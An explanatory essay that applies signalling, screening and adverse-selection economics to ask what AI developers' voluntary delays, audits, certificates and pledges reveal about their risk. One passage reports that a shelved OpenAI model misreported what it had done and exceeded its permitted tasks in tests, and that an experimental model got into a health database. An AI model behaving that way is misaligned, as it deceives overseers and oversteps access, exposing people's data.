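# What costly safety measures reveal about the risk of AI developers and deployers

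## What adopting a safety measure can reveal

AI developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use, sometimes pay for safety measures that nobody forces on them. They delay releases, hire outside auditors, seek certificates, add safeguards or buy insurance. Regulators, insurers, customers and investors can see these choices but very little else inside the firm, so they may treat the choices as evidence of how dangerous the firm or its system is. Economists have studied the same inference for decades, mostly for drivers, insurance buyers and used-car sellers, and have found that people who take a visible precaution are safer than average in some markets and more dangerous in others. Here, *adoption* means a firm's voluntary choice to pay for a safety measure that outsiders can see, and the *observer* is whoever draws a conclusion from that choice.

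### A taxi driver without a seat belt

The economist Alex Tabarrok described a small version of the problem in *Advantageous Selection*, a 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asked whether a taxi passenger should worry on seeing that the driver isn't wearing a seat belt.

A driver with no belt has more to lose in a crash and so ought to drive more carefully than the same driver would with one. That incentive is a reason for the passenger to stay calm. The reason to worry is selection, meaning which people end up in the unbelted group. Somebody who skips the belt probably takes chances in other ways too. Tabarrok thinks the selection effect is stronger and the passenger should worry, a view in line with a theory of careful insurance buyers that David Hemenway had put forward decades earlier. This view doesn't fit the textbook account of adverse selection, in which riskier parties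 buy more protection. On that account, the unbelted driver, who is "buying" less protection, should be the safer one.

Driving records mostly support Tabarrok. In *Overrepresentation of Seat Belt Non-Users in Traffic Crashes*, Hunter, Stutts and colleagues (1988) handed out 10,000 questionnaires at 72 sites in North Carolina, colour-coded by whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, and matched 4,505 replies to official driving histories. Over four years, the unbelted drivers had averaged 0.27 accidents each, against 0.20 for the belted drivers, and 0.54 traffic violations, against 0.32. Age and sex explained only part of the difference. These figures reflect both of Tabarrok's effects, because if unbelted drivers do compensate by driving more carefully, 0.27 is their accident rate after compensating.

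There is also some evidence on whether drivers compensate for safety measures by taking more risks. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway tended to follow the car in front more closely than belted drivers did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unbelted drivers take extra care. The best-known support for compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in the 1970s that the first US car safety rules had led to more accidents, though less harmful ones, and had left driver deaths unchanged. Peltzman has since told Chicago Booth that an undergraduate who handed in that analysis today would have to redo it. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data on belt use in every US jurisdiction. They found that wearing belts reduces traffic deaths overall, and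 found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers become more reckless.

The passenger should therefore worry, but only slightly, because in the North Carolina sample 21% of unbelted drivers had had at least one accident, against 17% of belted drivers and about 19% of everyone. The state also had a belt law by then, with a $25 fine, so the unbelted drivers were people willing to break it. Where no such law exists, going without a belt is more ordinary and might be a weaker sign of risk. *Selection effects can go both ways* (2026), a reply to Tabarrok on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, argues that when two real effects push in opposite directions, a study measures the difference between them in one place, and the sign of that difference may flip in another.

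### Four things an observer might want to know

In the AI version of the puzzle, a developer delays a release or a deployer buys an audit, and an observer wants to know how risky the firm is, but "risky" is ambiguous. The US standards agency NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. *Underlying risk* is then the expected harm from a firm's system and the way the firm uses it, before the visible measure takes effect. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that users and bystanders still face once all the firm's measures are in place. *Care* is how much weight the firm gives to harm, which affects all its precautions, including those outsiders can't see. A firm's *type* is the set of private facts about it that the observer would like to know but can't look up, including its underlying risk, its care and its wealth.

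Firms can rank in opposite orders on underlying and residual risk. Suppose one firm's system would cause $100 million of expected harm a year without a safeguard, and the firm adopts one that removes 90% of that harm. Another firm's system would cause $20 million, and that firm adopts no safeguard. The first firm has five times the underlying risk of the second but half the residual risk, so whether the adopter is "safer" depends on which risk is meant.

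OpenAI's decision to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra shows how the four can differ in practice. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. These findings should raise estimates of the model's underlying risk. The residual risk to customers fell, since they never received the model, but the risk to others did not necessarily fall to zero. A system can do damage before any release: Rai also mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got into an Australian health database. The decision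 is also some evidence of care, because giving up an October launch just before a developer conference is expensive, and a firm indifferent to harm would have had less reason to do it. But AI companies were under growing scrutiny at the time, and a firm that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

How long a measure lasts also matters. OpenAI paused some of its work on an Astra model in August 2026 but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Such a pause lowers residual risk temporarily. Any lasting reduction depends on what the developer fixes during the pause, which outsiders usually cannot see.

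It can also be hard to infer a firm's risk from its decision to get an audit. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for audit and advisory work, obtained a certificate called AIUC-1 in May 2026 after the audit firm Schellman examined its agents. Fieldguide advertised itself as the first in its category to obtain the certificate. It could have bought the certificate because it is careful, because its work is unusually sensitive, or because its customers like certificates. An audit also lowers residual risk only if the firm fixes what the auditor finds.

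An observer also can't assume that a conclusion about a developer applies to the deployers of its system. The same model may be fairly harmless when it drafts emails and much less so when it moves money. NIST points out that deployers may not recognise that their uses carry different risks from those the developer had in mind. This complicates the idea of type, because a firm sometimes doesn't know the private facts about itself either. Tabarrok has a similar doubt about life insurance, where a company with millions of records may know more about a customer's life expectancy than the customer does.

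### When adoption is good news

Whichever kind of risk the observer picks, one piece of arithmetic governs the inference. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived it for the trust seals that websites display, and it holds for any visible measure. Call firms safe or high-risk, and write P(adopt | safe) for the share of safe firms that adopt. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an adopter is safe:

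P(safe | adopt) = P(adopt | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(adopt)

Adoption is good news if this is larger than P(safe), the chance before anyone saw the choice. Dividing both sides by P(safe) leaves the condition that P(adopt | safe) exceeds P(adopt), the adoption rate among all firms. That overall rate is an average of the safe firms' rate and the high-risk firms' rate, so the safe firms can beat it only by beating the high-risk firms:

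P(adopt | safe) > P(adopt | high-risk)

The price of a measure and the sincerity of the firm affect what adoption reveals only by changing how often each kind of firm adopts the measure. If both kinds adopt an expensive measure equally often, its adoption doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

Suppose that 30 of 100 firms are high-risk, and that 80% of the safe firms and 40% of the high-risk firms adopt a safety measure. The adopters are then 56 safe firms and 12 high-risk ones, so 18% of adopters are high-risk, compared with 18 of the 32 non-adopters, or 56%. If instead 40% of the safe firms and 80% of the high-risk firms adopt the measure, adoption indicates higher risk, because 46% of adopters are high-risk, compared with 12.5% of non-adopters.

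| Safe firms that adopt | High-risk firms that adopt | High-risk share of adopters | High-risk share of non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 40% | 80% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 98% | 95% | 29% | 52% |

Even in the second row, most adopters are safe, because most firms are. "Bad news" means that the observer should think worse of the firm than before, though the firm may still be more likely safe than not. In the last row, the measure has become standard practice. Adopting it barely moves the estimate from 30%, but refusing it moves the estimate a long way, because 5% of high-risk firms refuse and only 2% of safe ones do. For example, if nearly every large developer publishes a safety policy, an observer would learn more about a developer from the absence of a policy than from its publication.

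Edelman shows that observers need not sort firms by true risk before counting who adopts, which they can seldom do. Comparing the adoption rates of safe and high-risk firms leads to the same conclusion as comparing the share of safe firms among adopters and non-adopters, because both comparisons test whether the number of safe adopters times the number of high-risk non-adopters exceeds the number of safe non-adopters times the number of high-risk adopters. In the first row of the table, that is 56 × 18 against 14 × 12. An observer can therefore wait for incidents, count them among adopters and non-adopters, and infer whether safer firms were more likely to adopt, provided that incidents are frequent enough to count and that both groups report them equally well. However, these incidents occur after the measure has taken effect, so the count reflects the risk that remains with the measure in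 place.

Dividing firms into two kinds is a simplification. *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, defines terms for the general case. For an unknown quantity such as safety, an observation is good news if its probability rises steadily as the quantity rises, bad news if it falls steadily, and neutral if it stays the same. Good news improves the estimate of any observer who was uncertain to begin with, whatever that observer believed. But some observations fit none of the three definitions. For example, 80% of middling firms might buy an audit, but only 30% of the safest, which see no need for one, and 30% of the most dangerous, which do not bother. An observer who is sure that a firm is not one of the most dangerous would then be right to take its audit as bad news, while an observer who is sure that it is not one of the safest would be right to take the same audit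 as good news.

### Predicting risk and reducing it

Everything so far concerns which firms are riskier. Whether the measure makes a firm less risky is a separate matter, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two with a pair of decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella needs a forecast, and the umbrella has no effect on the weather. A person who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. In their notation, a decision X₀ affects a payoff π that also depends on an outcome Y:

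dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct value of acting, such as staying dry. It depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the act on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An insurer quoting a premium to a firm that has passed an audit has an umbrella problem, because it needs to predict the firm's risk, while a regulator considering whether to make the audit compulsory has a rain-dance problem, because it needs to know whether the audit would change that risk.

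A workplace experiment shows that joining a programme can predict a good outcome even when the programme has no significant effect on it. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly invited 3,300 of them to join a programme of health checks and classes. In the year before it began, the employees who later joined had medical spending $1,384 lower on average than those who declined, and they were more likely to have used the campus gyms. But when Jones and colleagues compared everyone invited with the 1,534 employees in the control group, they found no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes in the first year, including medical spending. Comparing only joiners with non-joiners, as most earlier research did, would have produced an estimate of large savings, which the experiment ruled out.

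Participants had lower medical bills, but they were also more likely to have taken sick leave beforehand and less likely to have worked more than 50 hours a week. Joining was therefore a good sign for an employer worried about insurance costs, but might not have been for one worried about absences.

AI firms and their insurers have so far mostly treated the two questions as one. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, expects systems that pass its audit to earn better insurance terms. Its founder, Rune Kvist, compared this in an interview with Fortune (2025) to the discount that drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes. The discount could be justified because the audit leads firms to fix problems, or because the firms that volunteer for it were already safer. The insurer doesn't need to know which to set this year's premium. The difference will matter later, because a discount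 gives riskier firms a reason to seek the certificate too. If they can pass the audit without becoming safer, the certified group will become riskier while the premium stays low. Little is known about whether safety measures themselves reduce risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited.

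A firm's decision to delay a release or buy an audit may predict lower risk, higher risk, or neither. Adopters may be safer than other firms if careful managers buy visible precautions along with invisible ones. They may be riskier if the firms with the most dangerous systems have the most to gain from protection. Adoption may also be uninformative because firms of every kind adopt at about the same rate, for instance when a large customer requires the measure of all its suppliers. Each possibility is plausible for some measure in some market, and all three are consistent with Bayes' theorem, so choosing between them requires evidence about which firms adopt.

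## When a costly measure separates safe firms from risky ones

Adopting a costly safety measure is evidence that a firm is safe if safe firms adopt it more often than risky ones. The standard explanation of why they might do so began as a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the model, an employer can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones until after hiring them. Asking doesn't help, since every applicant will claim to be productive. But applicants can do something visible and expensive, such as getting a degree. Spence worked out when the degree would be a *signal*, a visible choice that different types make at different rates, and found that expense alone doesn't make it one.

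### Spence's model

Spence's example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group produces 1 for the employer and each worker in the second produces 2, regardless of education. Getting y units of education costs a worker y in the first group and y/2 in the second, counting time and effort as well as fees.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education produces 2 and anyone with fewer produces 1, and pays wages to match. Workers then have only two sensible choices, because education short of y* earns nothing and education beyond y* earns nothing extra. They can skip education and earn 1, or get exactly y* and earn 2 minus its cost. The first group skips it if

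1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1

and the second group gets it if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The employer hires them and finds that the educated ones produce 2 and the others 1, so it has no reason to change its belief. Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because each type of worker makes a different choice and can be identified by it.

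The sorting depends on the difference between the two groups' costs. If education cost everybody y, any requirement low enough to attract the second group would attract the first group too. A difference isn't always enough, though. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit wouldn't deter the first group and three would cost the second group more than the extra wage, so neither amount would separate the groups.

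In a *pooling* outcome, all types make the same choice, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. Spence found two such outcomes with the same workers and the same costs. In one, the employer assumes that anyone without a modest degree is unproductive, so everyone gets the degree to avoid the low wage. In the other, nobody gets educated, so the employer never meets an educated worker whose output might prove its beliefs wrong.

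### How a bigger reward can destroy the signal

Safety measures fit the same model. Suppose that 70 of 100 AI developers are safe and 30 are risky. A visible measure, such as a demanding audit, costs a safe developer 6 and a risky one 14, because the risky one has more to fix first. A developer gains R, in extra sales or cheaper insurance, if observers are certain it is safe, and p × R if they think it is safe with probability p. Observers assume that developers who don't adopt the measure are risky, so those developers gain nothing.

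At R = 10, a safe developer makes a net gain of 4 by adopting, while a risky one would lose 4. So only safe developers adopt, and observers can be certain that every adopter is safe.

At R = 16, that arrangement breaks down. If all the adopters were safe, a risky developer could join them and make 16 − 14 = 2. Some do join, but each one that joins makes observers a little less confident in the whole group. The joining stops when a risky developer just breaks even:

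p × 16 = 14, so p = 87.5%

When ten of the 30 risky developers have adopted the measure alongside all 70 safe ones, 87.5% of the 80 adopters are safe, and the other twenty risky developers have nothing to gain by adopting. In this *mixed* outcome, adoption is evidence that a firm is safe but doesn't prove it.

At R = 20, the break-even value of p is 14/20, or 70%, which is the share of safe developers in the whole population. All thirty risky developers can therefore adopt without making a loss. Every developer now adopts, so observers learn nothing from adoption.

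| Reward R | Risky developers that adopt | Safe share of adopters | Total spent on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 420 |
| 16 | 10 of 30 | 87.5% | 560 |
| 18 | 20 of 30 | 78% | 700 |
| 20 or more | 30 of 30 | 70% | 840 |

Doubling the reward from 10 to 20 has doubled what the industry spends, and the certificate no longer distinguishes safe firms from risky ones. An insurer that offers a bigger discount for a certificate, or a government that buys only from certified firms, also raises R. To keep the certificate informative, auditors would have to make it harder for risky firms to get as it became more valuable. If the measure also prevents harm, unlike education in Spence's model, the public may still be better off when every firm adopts it. A regulator might then want a large reward, while an insurer that uses the certificate to tell firms apart would prefer a small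 one.

The example also assumes that observers treat non-adopters as risky. If they instead treat non-adopters as average, at R = 10 every developer gains 7 by doing nothing. A safe developer that adopted would net only 4, even if everybody then believed it was safe. So nobody adopts, and observers learn nothing about a developer from its lack of an audit. All the developers, including the safe ones, are richer than when the measure separated safe from risky. Spence found the same in his example, where every worker would prefer a world without signalling if the two groups were the same size.

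Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, expects rewards to make signals in AI less informative for a related reason. Once people reward a signal that firms can produce without having the quality it is meant to show, firms will produce it for the reward. Rosenstock gives the example of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, formalise this idea. In their model, people differ in how they would act if nobody were watching and in how easily they can improve on that for show. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behaviour.

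There is evidence that preparing for a test doesn't always make it a worse signal. *Stakes and Signals* used a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. Score gaps between rich and poor students were wider when admission was at stake, which is consistent with wealthy students paying for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at university, perhaps because the effort of preparing was itself a sign of a good student. A developer's preparation for an audit could likewise be the start of real safety work or mostly paperwork, and the Brazilian result is some reason not to assume it is paperwork.

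AI has also made paperwork easier to produce. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), people show their ability through the quality of their work, which AI can help them produce. AI saves less able people more effort, so they turn to it first, which makes imitation easier and can support pooling. A published safety policy has the same problem, since a careless developer can have a model draft one. If AI cut the risky developers' cost in the example from 14 to 7, all of them would adopt the measure at R = 10, the reward at which it previously separated them perfectly from safe developers.

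### What AI safety measures cost a careless developer

The costs of 14 and 6 were assumptions, and the costs of real AI measures may be higher for the safer firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a market without credible outside audits, in which responsible developers spend more on safety internally while less cautious ones make similar claims and spend less.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted the costs of AI signals into four kinds in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The scheme comes from research on how states convince each other of their intentions. Quek (2020) derived it in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* from two distinctions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the size of the cost depends on what happens afterwards. The last column of the table applies Spence's condition to each kind.

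| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | One of CSET's AI examples | When a careless firm would pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | When others notice the breach and punish it |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | When it has to spend more to reach the same standard |
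| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | When each round of checks finds more to correct |
| Reducible cost | At once, but good conduct can win some of it back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | When it won't behave in the way that recovers the money |

In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs improved credibility only when they were high, whereas reducible costs improved it even when low. These results show what persuades observers, who may still be mistaken.

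CSET's best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first release of its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. CSET counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and thinks giving it up made the company's commitment to safety more credible. But a careless developer with the same chatbot would have lost about the same revenue by waiting, so the loss alone doesn't meet Spence's condition.

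A delay can still separate developers by how much they care about harm to others, because a careful developer values the harm that the delay prevents. Suppose waiting costs $50 million in sales and prevents $40 million of harm to other people. The net cost of waiting is then $10 million for a developer that gives this harm full weight and $50 million for one that ignores it. If waiting also brought a reputational gain worth between $10 million and $50 million, the careful developer would wait and the careless one would launch.

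Wealth can produce the same pattern. A company with years of cash in the bank can sit out a few months that would bankrupt a start-up, however careful the start-up's managers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and some developers can withstand that loss better than others. The harm that a delay prevents also depends on the system. A careful developer has the most reason to hold back its most dangerous model, which makes Anthropic's later decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview harder to interpret. A developer can partly solve this problem by promising to wait until its system passes a demanding test, rather than for a fixed number of months, because a system with more faults will then have to wait longer.

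An audit is a better candidate, because risky firms can gain less from it than safe ones even at the same cost. Suppose that every developer pays a fee of 6, that safe developers always pass and that risky ones pass 40% of the time. At R = 10, a risky developer's expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the fee, so it won't seek an audit. The fee deters risky developers as long as R is below 15. This works only if developers that fail lose the reward. If observers reward a developer merely for hiring an auditor, safe and risky developers get the same benefit for the same fee.

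A safety team's salaries cost a careful developer and a careless one about the same, and a rich developer can afford a team whose advice it plans to ignore. A team with the power to stop launches costs a careless developer more, because it will stop more of that developer's launches. Outsiders can seldom see whether a team has that power. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their pledges to the US government, and only two earned credit for empowering their trust and safety teams.

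Signing a pledge costs almost nothing, but a firm that later breaks it can lose business. A developer that expects to keep its pledge therefore expects to lose less than one that doesn't. Suppose a developer would lose 50 in business if outsiders noticed a breach, and they notice one breach in five. A risky developer with a 90% chance of breaking the pledge expects to lose 9, and a safe one with a 10% chance expects to lose 1. If the pledge is worth more than 9 to each of them, both sign, and signing doesn't separate them. The expected loss is even smaller if developers can quietly weaken their own pledges, as some have.

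Signing the White House pledges did little to separate companies that would do more to fulfill them from those that would do less. The 16 signatories' scores on the commitment to share information ranged from 25%, which six companies received, to 100% for Anthropic and OpenAI. The signing date might have helped an observer tell these companies apart, since those with high scores tended to sign early.

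Paying insiders to expose false promises makes those promises riskier for a developer to make. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the November 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a global system of whistleblower rewards. Insiders could be rewarded for reporting, for example, a secret data centre or a laboratory that shows its auditors a different model from the one that matters. In Spence's terms, the rewards would raise the cost of signalling for dishonest developers and barely change it for honest ones.

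Brundage calls a system or organisation "benign" if it isn't a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need to be confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm. This is hard to show because the same system has both harmless and harmful uses, and because the proof may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage wrote that no pre-release testing had come close to this standard. He also considers benignness a low bar, and it leaves out some harms, such as job losses.

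Since outsiders rarely know what a measure costs each firm, they may find it easier to judge how hard the measure is to fake. Rosenstock treats cost and fakeability as two ways of looking at the same thing. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't do the same. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. A statement of ethical principles is more like the frogs' colours because it is easier to fake. Its writers may be sincere, but they may not be the people who decide when to launch.

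Rosenstock concludes that an observer can't detect intentions and should look for visible behaviour that accompanies good conduct. The paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't measure any company's behaviour. Rosenstock also warns that some of the models the paper draws on are sensitive to their assumptions, and that a signal expensive enough to be convincing may be too expensive for a firm that has to compete.

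### When the risky side has more to gain

So far R has been the same for every developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case in which the more dangerous party gains more from being trusted. In it, the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and its rivals are considering a war to prevent this. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to reassure them, but the aggressive one has more to gain from peace, because it could use the time to finish its AI and then dominate everyone else. It will therefore match any sum that a restrained one would spend on reassurance, if the money is gone whatever it does later. This is why neither sunk nor installment costs can show rivals which kind of state they face.

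The developer example can show the same thing. Suppose R is 10 for safe developers but 15 for risky ones, because regulators would shut them down if they were found to be risky. A risky developer will then pay 14 to adopt the measure if observers believe that all adopters are safe. The measure can therefore no longer separate the two groups perfectly, even though it costs risky developers more than twice as much as safe ones.

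Patell and Guest identify two other problems, power shift and type shift. In a power shift, a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial to a state that has grown much stronger. In a type shift, the state's intentions change after it sends the signal, perhaps because different people are now in charge. Similar problems might arise with a developer if its next model earned far more than any fine, or if the managers who ordered an audit left. These problems should be milder for firms than for a state that no longer has to fear anyone, though, because courts and customers can normally still punish a firm.

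Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets that a state places in escrow and gets back only if it keeps its promise. But they note that such schemes have little precedent and that the deposit might have to be enormous. Their pessimism applies mainly to the hardest case, in which rivals are sure the United States will gain overwhelming power. If rivals are unsure of this, several imperfect measures together might reassure them enough to prevent a war.

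### What silence reveals

An observer may also learn something from a firm that publishes nothing. The economists Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each formalized the argument in 1981. Suppose that five developers have safety scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and that they can publish or withhold their scores but can't lie about them. If they all keep quiet, observers assume that each has the average score, 50. The developers with 75 and 100 therefore publish, because their scores are above that average. The average among the silent ones falls to 25, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 12.5, so the developer with 25 also publishes. Only the developer with 0 stays silent, and observers can work out its score.

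Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory, because observers could assume the worst about any firm that kept quiet. But it depends on observers knowing that each firm has a result to publish. Suppose there are five more developers, of average safety, that have never run the test. If the developers with scores of 0 and 25 also stay silent, the average score in the silent group is 39. Both look safer as part of that group than they would if they published, so neither has a reason to publish.

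Unravelling can also stop because publishing can harm a developer. Suppose it creates a legal risk that takes away 15 points. In the original group of five, the developer with 25 would get 10 by publishing and 12.5 by keeping quiet, so it doesn't publish. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The other nine didn't necessarily have terrible results to hide. The index points out that companies publish tests of what their models can do because these help sales, while reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely.

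Outside evaluators can't always supply the missing information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 providers had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. When no outside report appears, an observer can't tell whether nobody tested the system or the provider blocked the findings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a contract that would remove some of this doubt. Evaluators would work inside the developer. An exit clause would let the developer block publication of their findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of their work. Observers would then know that findings existed. A blocked report would be bad news, but only moderately so, because the developer might have a good reason to block it, for instance if it described a weakness that attackers could use.

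### Firms that don't need the signal

Sometimes the safest firms are the ones that skip a measure. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling. They imagine job applicants worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer, with as many worth 400 as 900. The middling and best applicants had good school grades and can mention them for free, but the worst would have to lie and risk getting caught. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the best applicants, criticises the worst, and is equally likely to praise or criticise a middling one.

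Suppose the employer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for one of the best or one of the worst, and so expects (400 + 900)/2 = 650, which is less. The best applicants can count on praise from the old boss, so they keep quiet and get 900 rather than 700. The worst also keep quiet, as long as lying would cost them at least 300. So only middling applicants mention their grades, as the employer believed.

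The former boss needn't be fully reliable. If a quarter of the best applicants get a bad reference and a quarter of the worst get a good one, the best still do slightly better by staying quiet, with an expected payoff of 712.5 against 700. In 1995, Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea with human subjects, using two versions of a game that differed only in whether the receiver had extra, noisy information about the sender. At first, subjects played both versions almost identically. Many of the highest types then learned to skip the signal when the receiver had the extra information, but almost none did otherwise.

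In AI, a government testing institute or a long public record of incidents could play the role of the former boss. A developer with an excellent record might not bother with a basic certificate that middling firms are eager to show. The developers without the certificate would then include both the safest and the most dangerous, and an observer would need the record to tell them apart. A start-up with no record can't countersignal, so its lack of a certificate is harder to excuse. In the model of Feltovich and colleagues, if the signal becomes too costly for middling types, they stop sending it, and the best types have to start sending it to stand out from them. A certifier that wants the safest developers to apply might therefore do better to make its test harder than to make it cheaper.

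## When the riskiest firms buy the most protection

In Spence's model, a degree is harder for unproductive workers to earn than for productive ones, so having one suggests that a worker is productive. Buying insurance, however, often suggests higher risk, because at a given price the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. This is called adverse selection. If AI safety measures work like insurance, an observer who sees a firm buy one should raise their estimate of the firm's underlying risk.

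### How a market loses its safest customers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave the first formal account of the problem, using the example of used cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Their departure lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less and more owners drop out.

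In insurance, buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, and the safest buyers drop out. For example, five customers might have expected losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 a year, and each might be willing to pay up to 25% more than their expected loss for full cover. An insurer that can't tell them apart and only wants to break even charges the average, 30. The two safest would pay at most 12.5 and 25, so they leave. The other three have an average expected loss of 40, so the premium rises to 40. The safest of them would pay at most 37.5 and leaves too. The premium then rises to 45, which the last two are willing to pay.

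The market settles there, with two customers insured, although all five would have paid more than it costs to cover them. If they were willing to pay only 10% extra, only the riskiest customer would remain. Akerlof showed that a market can even disappear. Someone who knew only which customers had insurance could still learn something about risk, because the average expected loss is 45 for insured customers and 20 for uninsured ones.

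### How a choice of policies reveals risk

Besides raising the price, insurers can offer a choice of policies that leads customers to reveal their own risk, as Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In their model, customers differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers don't. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, illustrates the model with two equally large groups. Low-risk customers have a 20% chance of losing 100, and high-risk customers have a 60% chance of the same loss.

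A single policy for everyone can't last. At the break-even price of 40 for full cover, low-risk customers pay twice their expected loss, so a rival can offer them less cover at a better rate. High-risk customers value cover more because they expect to claim three times as often, so a well-designed offer attracts only the low-risk customers. The original insurer keeps the high-risk customers and loses money.

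A pair of policies can last. Suppose every customer has wealth of 100 and values money by its square root, a common way to represent a dislike of risk. One policy covers the whole loss and costs 60. The other pays 20 after a loss and costs 4. A high-risk customer with full cover has 40 left whatever happens, while one with the small policy has 96 without an accident and 16 after one. The two policies are worth

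full cover: √40 = 6.325

small policy: 0.4 × √96 + 0.6 × √16 = 6.319

so the high-risk customer just prefers full cover. For a low-risk customer, full cover is also worth 6.325, but the small policy is worth 0.8 × √96 + 0.2 × √16 = 8.638, which also beats the 8 from having no insurance. Each group picks a different policy, and both policies break even.

Designing a choice like this is called *screening*. The uninformed side moves first, by writing the menu, whereas in Spence's model the informed side moves first, by getting a degree. Here, buying more cover indicates higher risk. The sorting leaves low-risk customers worse off and does not benefit high-risk customers. Low-risk customers would gladly buy full cover at 20, but no insurer can offer it without attracting high-risk customers too.

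The sorting can break down when high-risk customers are rare. If they make up 1% of the market, full cover for everybody costs only 20.4 each. A low-risk customer who buys it has a utility of √79.6 = 8.92, which is higher than with the small policy, so low-risk customers would switch and the pair of policies would not last. But a rival can undercut the single policy too, and Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that such a market may have no equilibrium.

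Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revisited the model and let customers and insurers choose what to disclose. They found that an equilibrium always exists. In it, everyone holds the same basic policy, and high-risk customers top it up to full cover with a second policy that they don't disclose. Riskier customers still buy more protection in total, but an observer who saw only the basic policy couldn't tell which customers were riskier.

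### Testing the prediction on French drivers

If riskier customers buy more cover, customers with more cover should have more accidents. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) turned this into what economists now call the positive correlation test. An earlier survey, *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori, 1999), explains the method. One equation uses what the insurer knows about a driver to predict whether they will buy extra cover, and another uses the same facts to predict whether they will have an accident. The test checks whether drivers who buy more cover than predicted also have more accidents than predicted.

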